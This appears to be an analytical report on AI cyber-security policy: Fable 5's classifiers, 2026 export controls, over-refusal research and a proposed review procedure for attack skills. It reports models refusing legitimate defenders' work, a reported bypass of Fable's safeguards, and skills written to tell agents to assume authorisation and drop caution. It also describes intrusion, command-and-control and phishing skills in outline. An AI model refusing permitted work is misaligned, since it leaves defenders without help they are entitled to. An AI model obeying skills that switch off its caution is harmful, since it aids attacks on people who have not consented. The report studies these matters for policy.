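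Separate AI systems called *classifiers* monitor the conversation. At launch, when they detected a risky request, they stopped Fable from answering, passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and notified the user. Anthropic considered this much better for users than a refusal. But Opus 4.8 had its own cyber safeguards, so a tester wouldn't always get an answer from it either.

Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups.

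| Group | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, evading antivirus programs | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
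| Benign | Fixing known flaws, reading security logs, teaching | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the prohibited work, such as evading antivirus programs. It blocks these techniques anyway because it considers them much more useful to attackers than to defenders.

Fable should help find a flaw if other widely available models could find it, but not if only Fable could. A registry could similarly check whether a skill adds anything to what an ordinary agent can already do. The answer would change as models improved, so the registry would have to keep reviewing old decisions.

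The classifiers also have what Anthropic calls a *safety margin*. They deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In Anthropic's own hacking evaluations, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, though these didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards.

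### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order was much blunter than License Exception ACE, which depends on where recipients are, what kind of organisation they belong to and whether they are likely to misuse a tool.

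Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. American defenders lost access even though the rule wasn't aimed at them. A rule about users works only if the company can verify the relevant fact about each user, and an email address and a payment card don't establish citizenship.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The government's letter gave no details, so this account of its reasons comes from Anthropic, which opposed the order.

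The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, but fixing it still left ordinary programmers with less help. A company under government pressure has a strong reason to tighten its safeguards, because the government can see a bypass more easily than the work a stricter classifier interrupts.

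### Refusals of legitimate defenders

Companies acknowledge that their models refuse some legitimate security work, but their figures don't show how much. Some of OpenAI's security partners complained that earlier GPT models had refused dual-use questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI responded in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions for its most thoroughly verified users. Anthropic said in June that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad.

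The best-known number is Anthropic's estimate that Fable's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. This figure covers all customers, includes blocks for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, and counts correct blocks along with mistaken ones. If 3% of all sessions involved security work, the safeguards could interrupt every defender and still trigger in under 5% of sessions overall.

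Unverified users can still review code, patch known problems and look for flaws in their own source code, but Anthropic warns that malware analysis and exploit validation may be interrupted. Even approved users report being wrongly blocked, and Anthropic and OpenAI both invite them to send in details. Those reports could help the companies correct individual errors, but they would undercount wrongful blocks, since a tester with a deadline may switch to another model instead of reporting the block.

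A better measure would start with a random sample of security requests from verified customers. Outside testers could judge which requests were legitimate, and the company could publish the share of those that its safeguards blocked for each tier. The company would need the customers' consent, because penetration test records may describe weaknesses that the client hasn't fixed.

### Who is left out

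Independent penetration testers lose the most under these rules. Anthropic and OpenAI accept individuals at the defensive level but reserve penetration testing and exploit development for organisations. Anthropic explicitly accepts bug bounty hunters for Defense Access, which covers confirming flaws. However, building a working exploit to convince a sceptical company may fall in the higher tier.

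The difference has practical reasons. A company has a legal identity, staff who can supervise one another and a reputation to lose, and it can make promises about devices and background checks. But many researchers work alone, and the person who finds a flaw in a small open-source program may be a student without a company's backing.

People in some countries can't use the programmes at all. Anthropic's usage policy bars anyone from providing access to its services in violation of its list of supported regions, and security credentials don't change that. A hospital in an unsupported country may run the same software as an American hospital and face the same attackers. People who want to stay anonymous for fear of legal threats also have to choose between privacy and access, because both routes for individuals require proof of identity.

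### Skills in the companies' own directories

Anthropic reviews software for its own directory, and its rules mention skills by name. According to Anthropic's submission guide, a skill can enter only as part of a *plugin*, a package that may also contain other tools. The plugin's code must be public on GitHub before the plugin is listed.

Under Anthropic's directory policy, software must not break the usage policy or "facilitate" breaking it, and must not help users get around Claude's safeguards. Descriptions must match what the software does. Skills may not contain hidden instructions or tell Claude to fetch further instructions from elsewhere, which blocks one way to deliver malicious updates. Developers must also provide verified contact details.

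It is unclear from these rules whether the directory accepts penetration-testing skills. The word "facilitate" could exclude almost any of them, since a criminal might use one to break the policy. But the usage policy explicitly permits authorised testing and the development of tools for it. Anthropic also requires submitters to promise that the "ordinary, intended use" of their software complies with the law and the directory policy. That phrase suggests a more lenient reading, under which a testing skill could qualify despite the risk of misuse. This reading is similar to the Budapest Convention's test of what a tool was primarily designed for.

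The directory policy doesn't cover skills that users copy from ClawHub or GitHub, but the usage policy still applies to how they use them. OpenAI's and Google's general usage policies also apply to such use, though they don't mention skills. OpenAI also distributes its own attack tools through its Daybreak plugin for Codex, which includes a component for authorised security assessments.

### When a skill claims that the work is authorised

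Many attack skills state that the user has permission to test the target. A model should give this statement almost no weight as evidence of permission, because the author wrote it before anyone had chosen a target, and it is the same whether a tester or a criminal loads the skill.

Giving it too much weight is risky because the CISPA study found that models refused less often when a harmful request came with a relevant skill installed. A skill that tells the agent to assume permission and ask no questions deserves extra suspicion. If its purpose is to switch off the model's caution, it would probably also break Anthropic's directory rule against getting around safeguards.

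If a skill openly describes its targets as people who haven't consented, the model should believe it, because an honest tester has no reason to write that. Anthropic's programme similarly prohibits requests with a stated malicious purpose in every tier, whatever the customer's credentials.

According to Anthropic, whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it "and under what authorization". A verified account is good evidence of who the user is, but a model has to rely mostly on what the user says to judge whether a particular job is authorized. A user who names the client, the systems in scope and the dates of the test gives more information than one who says only "follow the skill". An agent can sometimes check part of what the user says, for example by reading a company's public bug bounty page to see whether it lists the target.

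A well-written skill can help by telling the agent to ask for those details and to stop if the user can't supply them. A criminal could invent a client or delete the instruction. But if the company keeps the conversation, its investigators can check whether the client is real, and they have a reason to close the account if it isn't.

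## Four security skills judged by each test

Unlike an AI company, a registry can't ask about the client and the target, so it has to judge the skill itself. Four invented skills, ranging from harmless to plainly criminal, show how much the result depends on the test.

- The *detection skill* writes rules that raise an alarm when a company's logs contain signs of an attack.
- The *Linux skill* looks for settings on a Linux machine that would let an ordinary user gain administrator rights, then tries the most promising one to prove that it works.
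- The *remote-control skill* operates software that someone has already planted on compromised machines. It sends commands to many machines at once and disguises the traffic.
- The *bank skill* imitates the login page of a named bank, writes messages that lure the bank's customers there, and saves the passwords they type.

None of them deceives the person who installs it. The Linux and remote-control skills both state that they are for authorised testing.

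| Test | Detection skill | Linux skill | Remote-control skill | Bank skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Pass | Pass, as a security check | Depends on whether the rule covers function or purpose | Fail |
| Intent | Pass | Pass, if the author is honest | Pass, if the author is honest | Fail |
| End-use | Pass for almost any use | Pass with the machine owner's permission | Pass in an authorised exercise | Fail, because the customers haven't agreed |
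| End-user | Pass for anyone | Pass for administrators and testers | Pass for verified attack teams | Could pass for a verified tester |
| Effects | Pass | Borderline, since it affects one machine at a time | Fail, since it affects many machines at once | Fail |

The bank skill fails every test except possibly the end-user test. A rule that checked only people's credentials would let a verified tester have it. A bank can agree to an attack on its own systems, but it can't agree on its customers' behalf to the theft of their passwords. A list of trusted users therefore needs a second rule about which skills even those users may not have.

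The design test gives two different results for the remote-control skill. The skill performs command and control, a function on the export control list, but its stated purpose could keep it outside the Budapest Convention.

The intent and end-use tests barely distinguish the Linux skill from the remote-control skill, because both pass if everyone involved is honest. The effects test distinguishes them. Someone using the Linux skill must already have an account on the machine and gains control of only that machine, while someone using the remote-control skill could control hundreds. A moderator can see this difference in the two files without knowing who wrote or uses them.

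Anthropic's cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 use different categories. They treat defensive monitoring as benign, gaining higher privileges as high-risk dual use, and command and control as prohibited. They don't cover fraud without malware, so stopping the bank skill, the most obviously criminal of the four, might depend on other safeguards.

### Proposals to judge the content

Several research groups proposed in 2026 that AI companies should judge a security request by what the answer would do and give little weight to the user's stated purpose. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed proposal in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They tried two requests to collect credentials from cloud storage and delete the activity logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, but three leading models refused one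 and complied with the other.

Their framework rates each request on five features. The ratings below are rough guesses at how it might treat requests to run the two middle skills.

| Feature | What it measures | Linux skill | Remote-control skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer carries out | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow | Low to medium | High |
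| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer supplies | 1–3 years' experience | 3–10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much it could improve security | Significant | Moderate |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users ask for it | Occasional | Quite uncommon |

To choose these features, security experts wrote sample requests and labelled them, ignoring any stated purpose. They then looked for pairs with identical labels that seemed to deserve different treatment, and revised the features until they found no more obvious ones. For example, a user may want software to start automatically when a device starts. Standard catalogues of attack techniques classify this the same way on a Windows computer and a Cisco network device, but the framework rates the Windows request as lower risk, simpler and more common among legitimate users.

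Companies can build strict or lenient rules from the ratings. The strictest sample rule allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would rule out the remote-control skill and possibly the Linux skill. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this rule would block many legitimate requests.

The paper illustrates the framework with selected requests but doesn't measure how often it leads to good decisions. The experts disagreed about some ratings, and the paper calls the frequency labels "highly subjective". Registries have an extra difficulty because they can see downloads but not requests.

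In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower idea, scoring proofs of concept by how much work remains before someone could use them in an attack. Level 1 code only shows that an attacker can reach a flaw. Level 2 gives the attacker a limited effect, level 3 gives a strong, reusable capability, and level 4 achieves the harmful result or needs only trivial changes to do so.

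Three security experts scored 430 tasks. Pairs of experts gave the same score 52.5% of the time, and agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a task belonged in the lower two levels or the upper two. Random labels in the same proportions would agree on that split about 54% of the time. The scale therefore captures real differences between tasks, but at that rate two moderators using it to decide which skills to restrict would still disagree on more than one in six.

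To check that the score reflects real effort, the researchers asked two open-weight models to write full exploits, with and without a working proof of concept. At level 4, the proof of concept raised the models' combined successes from 36 to 52 out of 54, but this was nearly guaranteed because a level 4 proof of concept is already almost an exploit. The rise at level 3, from 25 to 35 out of 48, is better evidence. The models never succeeded on nine of the 12 level 1 tasks, but those nine may have been impossible, since the researchers had no confirmed exploit for them.

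They also tested how ten models handled the tasks. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including the 157 proofs of concept at levels 1 and 2. A simple rule, to analyse any flaw but never write attack code, would have scored slightly higher than all ten models on the study's main measure. The companies may still be able to distinguish the levels, because some of them deliberately block exploit work for unverified users. Over 99% of the closed models' refusals came from the companies' filters rather than the models, so a company that wanted finer distinctions would mainly have to change its filters.

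In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) focus on the target. They propose that an agent always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid or transport systems, always help with practice targets, and consider the context for everything else. They want the agent to examine the target before deciding. In tests on realistic websites from the always-refuse group, agents examined the target and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

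The rule is easy to state, but "always refuse" would exclude a hospital's own testers, and a hospital needs security testing as much as a shop does. Most security work also falls into the context-dependent group, where the rule gives little guidance.

In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue that a developer should withhold a tool if it helps malicious use significantly more than it helps defence. This describes the right trade-off, but it doesn't include a way to measure either side.

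### An objection from defenders

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues argue that models should reason about intent and authorisation, because defenders and attackers use the same words. They collected 2,390 requests from an American contest in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused 30.5% of the requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others.

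Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests with such a statement and 11.6% of those without one. Removing the statement from refused requests lowered the 21.8% to 13.7%, though some of that drop could be chance, since the researchers re-ran only requests that the models had already refused once. The three models date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date.

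Newer models also respond poorly to unverified claims. Saebo and colleagues added a short explanation to 50 tasks, saying, for example, that the user was a student or was testing a client's systems. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of risky requests without an explanation and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one, depending on the explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request but helped with fewer of the safe ones.

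These results are evidence against judging requests by their vocabulary, which the content proposals don't recommend. A careful content test would allow a request to analyse malware, even if its wording is alarming. But it can't help a defender who needs an exploit, because the right answer depends on whether the defender has permission, which someone has to check separately.

### A procedure for registries and AI companies

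A registry could combine these ideas with the older tests in five steps. The AI company would add a sixth step when someone uses the skill.

| Step | Registry | AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Check for harm to the installer | Yes, before listing | Can check again when an agent loads the skill |
| 2. Judge the content | Yes | Yes, together with the request |
| 3. Weigh evidence about the publisher | Yes | Seldom has any |
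| 4. Choose an outcome | List, label, restrict or remove | Help, ask for verification or refuse |
| 5. Give reasons and hear appeals | Yes | Yes, for its own decisions |
| 6. Check the target and the permission | No | Yes, as far as anyone can |

**Step 1: harm to the installer.** The reviewer looks for hidden behaviour unrelated to the skill's stated task. *OpenSkillRisk* uses a similar definition to select its test cases. A scanner flag should not block a skill by itself, but should send it to a person who decides only whether the skill acts against its installer. A penetration tester could reasonably object to automatic blocking because malicious skills are rare, which makes most flags wrong, and because security tools are flagged disproportionately often. An attack skill with no hidden behaviour of this kind passes and goes on to the next step.

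**Step 2: the content.** The reviewer answers four questions:

- Is the skill aimed at real people or organisations that haven't agreed?
- Is it nearly ready to cause harm?
- Does it add much to what public tools and an ordinary agent can already do?
- Would defenders lose much without it?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the registry removes the skill. Naming a company isn't enough for a yes, since the company may run a bug bounty programme that invites such tests. If the answer is no, the registry restricts a skill that is nearly ready and adds a lot. If a skill meets only one of those conditions, the registry labels it for its attack content. Everything else gets an ordinary listing. An attack skill moves one level towards removal if defenders would lose little without it. A skill that helps researchers report flaws privately would do well on the last question, for the same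 reason that export controls exempt vulnerability disclosure.

How much capability a skill adds can change as public tools improve. In a draft scale for rating ways around its safeguards, Anthropic cites Log4Shell, a software flaw. Helping someone find it in December 2021 would have been serious, but doing so now adds no capability because every scanner detects it. Anthropic's scale gives the most weight to help for experts, but a registry should also consider novices, who have more reason to install ready-made instructions.

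A skill shouldn't get a more lenient result just because it tells the agent to ask for human approval. Happe and colleagues point out that such checks help honest users avoid accidents but don't stop a criminal, who can approve the attack.

An author could defeat this step by dividing an attack among several skills that each look minor. Linder and colleagues recognise the same weakness in judging single requests. A registry can reduce it by reviewing a publisher's related skills together, along with any others the agent would load by following them. The registry won't notice when a user combines skills from different authors, but the AI company may notice because it can see the whole session.

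Step 3 considers the publisher. Evidence about the author helps explain why someone wrote the skill, but not who will download it. It should therefore be able to justify restricting a skill instead of removing it, but not opening access to a restricted skill. It should never prevent the removal of a skill aimed at people who haven't agreed to be targeted.

Anonymous researchers might reasonably complain that this favours established firms. To limit the unfairness, the registry should judge the content first and never count missing evidence against an author. Most anonymous authors would then get the same result as a firm, and only those whose skills were close to removal would be worse off.

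In step 4 (the outcome), a label should state who could be harmed, for example "Attacks other systems; needs the owner's permission". This attack label should be separate from ordinary security warnings, because labels lose their value if nearly every skill has one. Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector reported at least one security finding for 91.4% of the ClawHub skills they collected.

*The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* (2026) offers a possible model for restricted skills. It proposes a registry of the ways fraudsters manipulate people. Logged-in researchers and defenders could read descriptions of common attacks, but only vetted organisations such as banks, phone companies and victim-support groups could see which traits make people vulnerable. Users would have to keep access logs, the operator could withdraw access, and a yearly report would cover approvals,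 withdrawals and confirmed misuse.

Restricting a text file is hard because one approved user can post a copy elsewhere. Verifying people also costs money, and a restricted skill may lose the export exemption for published information. These are strong reasons to restrict very few skills. For those few, restriction still keeps out casual browsers and gives investigators a list of who had access. Before restricting or removing a skill, a moderator can ask the author to change it, much as biology reviewers do with mitigation plans.

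**Step 5: reasons and appeals.** The registry tells the author which of the four questions decided the case and which passage caused the problem. A different moderator hears any appeal. GitHub's *Appeal and Reinstatement* also covers decisions not to act, which would let a bank challenge a registry's decision to leave a skill online.

Criminals can learn from the reasons too. But if an author responds by deleting a ready-made attack script, the skill is less dangerous. If the author changes only the description, the answers to the four questions stay the same, and so should the decision. The registry should also avoid publicly calling a removed dual-use skill "malicious". Liu and colleagues made no public accusations in ambiguous cases, partly because a wrong label can hurt people who maintain testing tools.

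The AI company should handle **step 6, the target and the permission**, because it sees the request and often the systems the agent connects to. Jones and colleagues warn that agents "cannot reliably verify legitimate authorization", but the company can still check that the agent stays within the systems and dates the user has given. It should store verified permissions in the account's settings, as OpenAI does with its approved levels of access, because models respond erratically to claims in a prompt.

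The larger problem is that a refused user can switch to an open-weight model and run it privately. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, three open-weight models almost never refused and completed about 60% of the risky tasks. The sixth step can't prevent this, so it protects mainly against people who depend on the strongest closed models or don't know how to run a different model. The registry's steps are useful partly because they apply whichever model the user has.

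### The Linux skill

The Linux skill contains no hidden instructions, but an agent might still use it on the installer's own computer. The first step reveals this danger, which Aguirre also saw in the antigravity collection. The listing should warn about it separately from any danger to other people.

The skill names no target. It is nearly ready to cause harm, because an agent can use it to gain administrator rights without writing anything new. It adds little, since free tools already perform these checks and a capable agent could probably do the rest. Removing it would deprive administrators of a convenient way to find and fix bad settings. It therefore gets a label, regardless of who wrote it.

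A moderator might also ask the author to have the agent report weak settings by default and try to exploit one only when the user asks. A criminal could easily reverse that change, but it would make an administrator less likely to break a working server.

The AI company may be stricter than the registry. On Fable 5, for example, the safeguards could stop an unverified administrator from using the skill, even on her own server. The company could reduce this problem by letting anyone run the checks and requiring verification only for the attempt to gain control. It could also treat a throwaway practice machine differently from a business's live server.

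### The remote-control skill

The remote-control skill also passes the first step. It names no target and is ready to use once someone has planted the software. It adds more than the Linux skill because it lets one person manage many compromised machines while hiding from defenders. Red teams need it to test whether a client's staff would notice a serious intruder. Losing the skill would be a real loss to them but would affect few other defenders. The result is restricted access.

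If the author is a security firm with a public record of authorised exercises, the case against removal is stronger, but the skill stays restricted because anyone could use an open copy. If the author is anonymous, the result is the same unless the reviewer doubts that defenders need the skill. The moderator could offer a less restrictive listing for a version that explains how the traffic looks to a defender and omits the instructions for disguising it.

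A registry that cannot verify users has to choose between an open label and removal. For this skill, removal seems better, because the red teams that need it can get it directly from the firm. The registry could keep a page that describes the skill and tells testers how to apply. The firm would then have to vet applicants, which a solo author may not be able to do.

When a red team loads the skill, the AI company can check that the team's account is approved for such work, for example through Anthropic's Red Team Access. The team could give the company a list of the 40 machines the client has agreed to include. If the agent tries to send a command to a machine that isn't on the list, the company's software can block the command until the client agrees.
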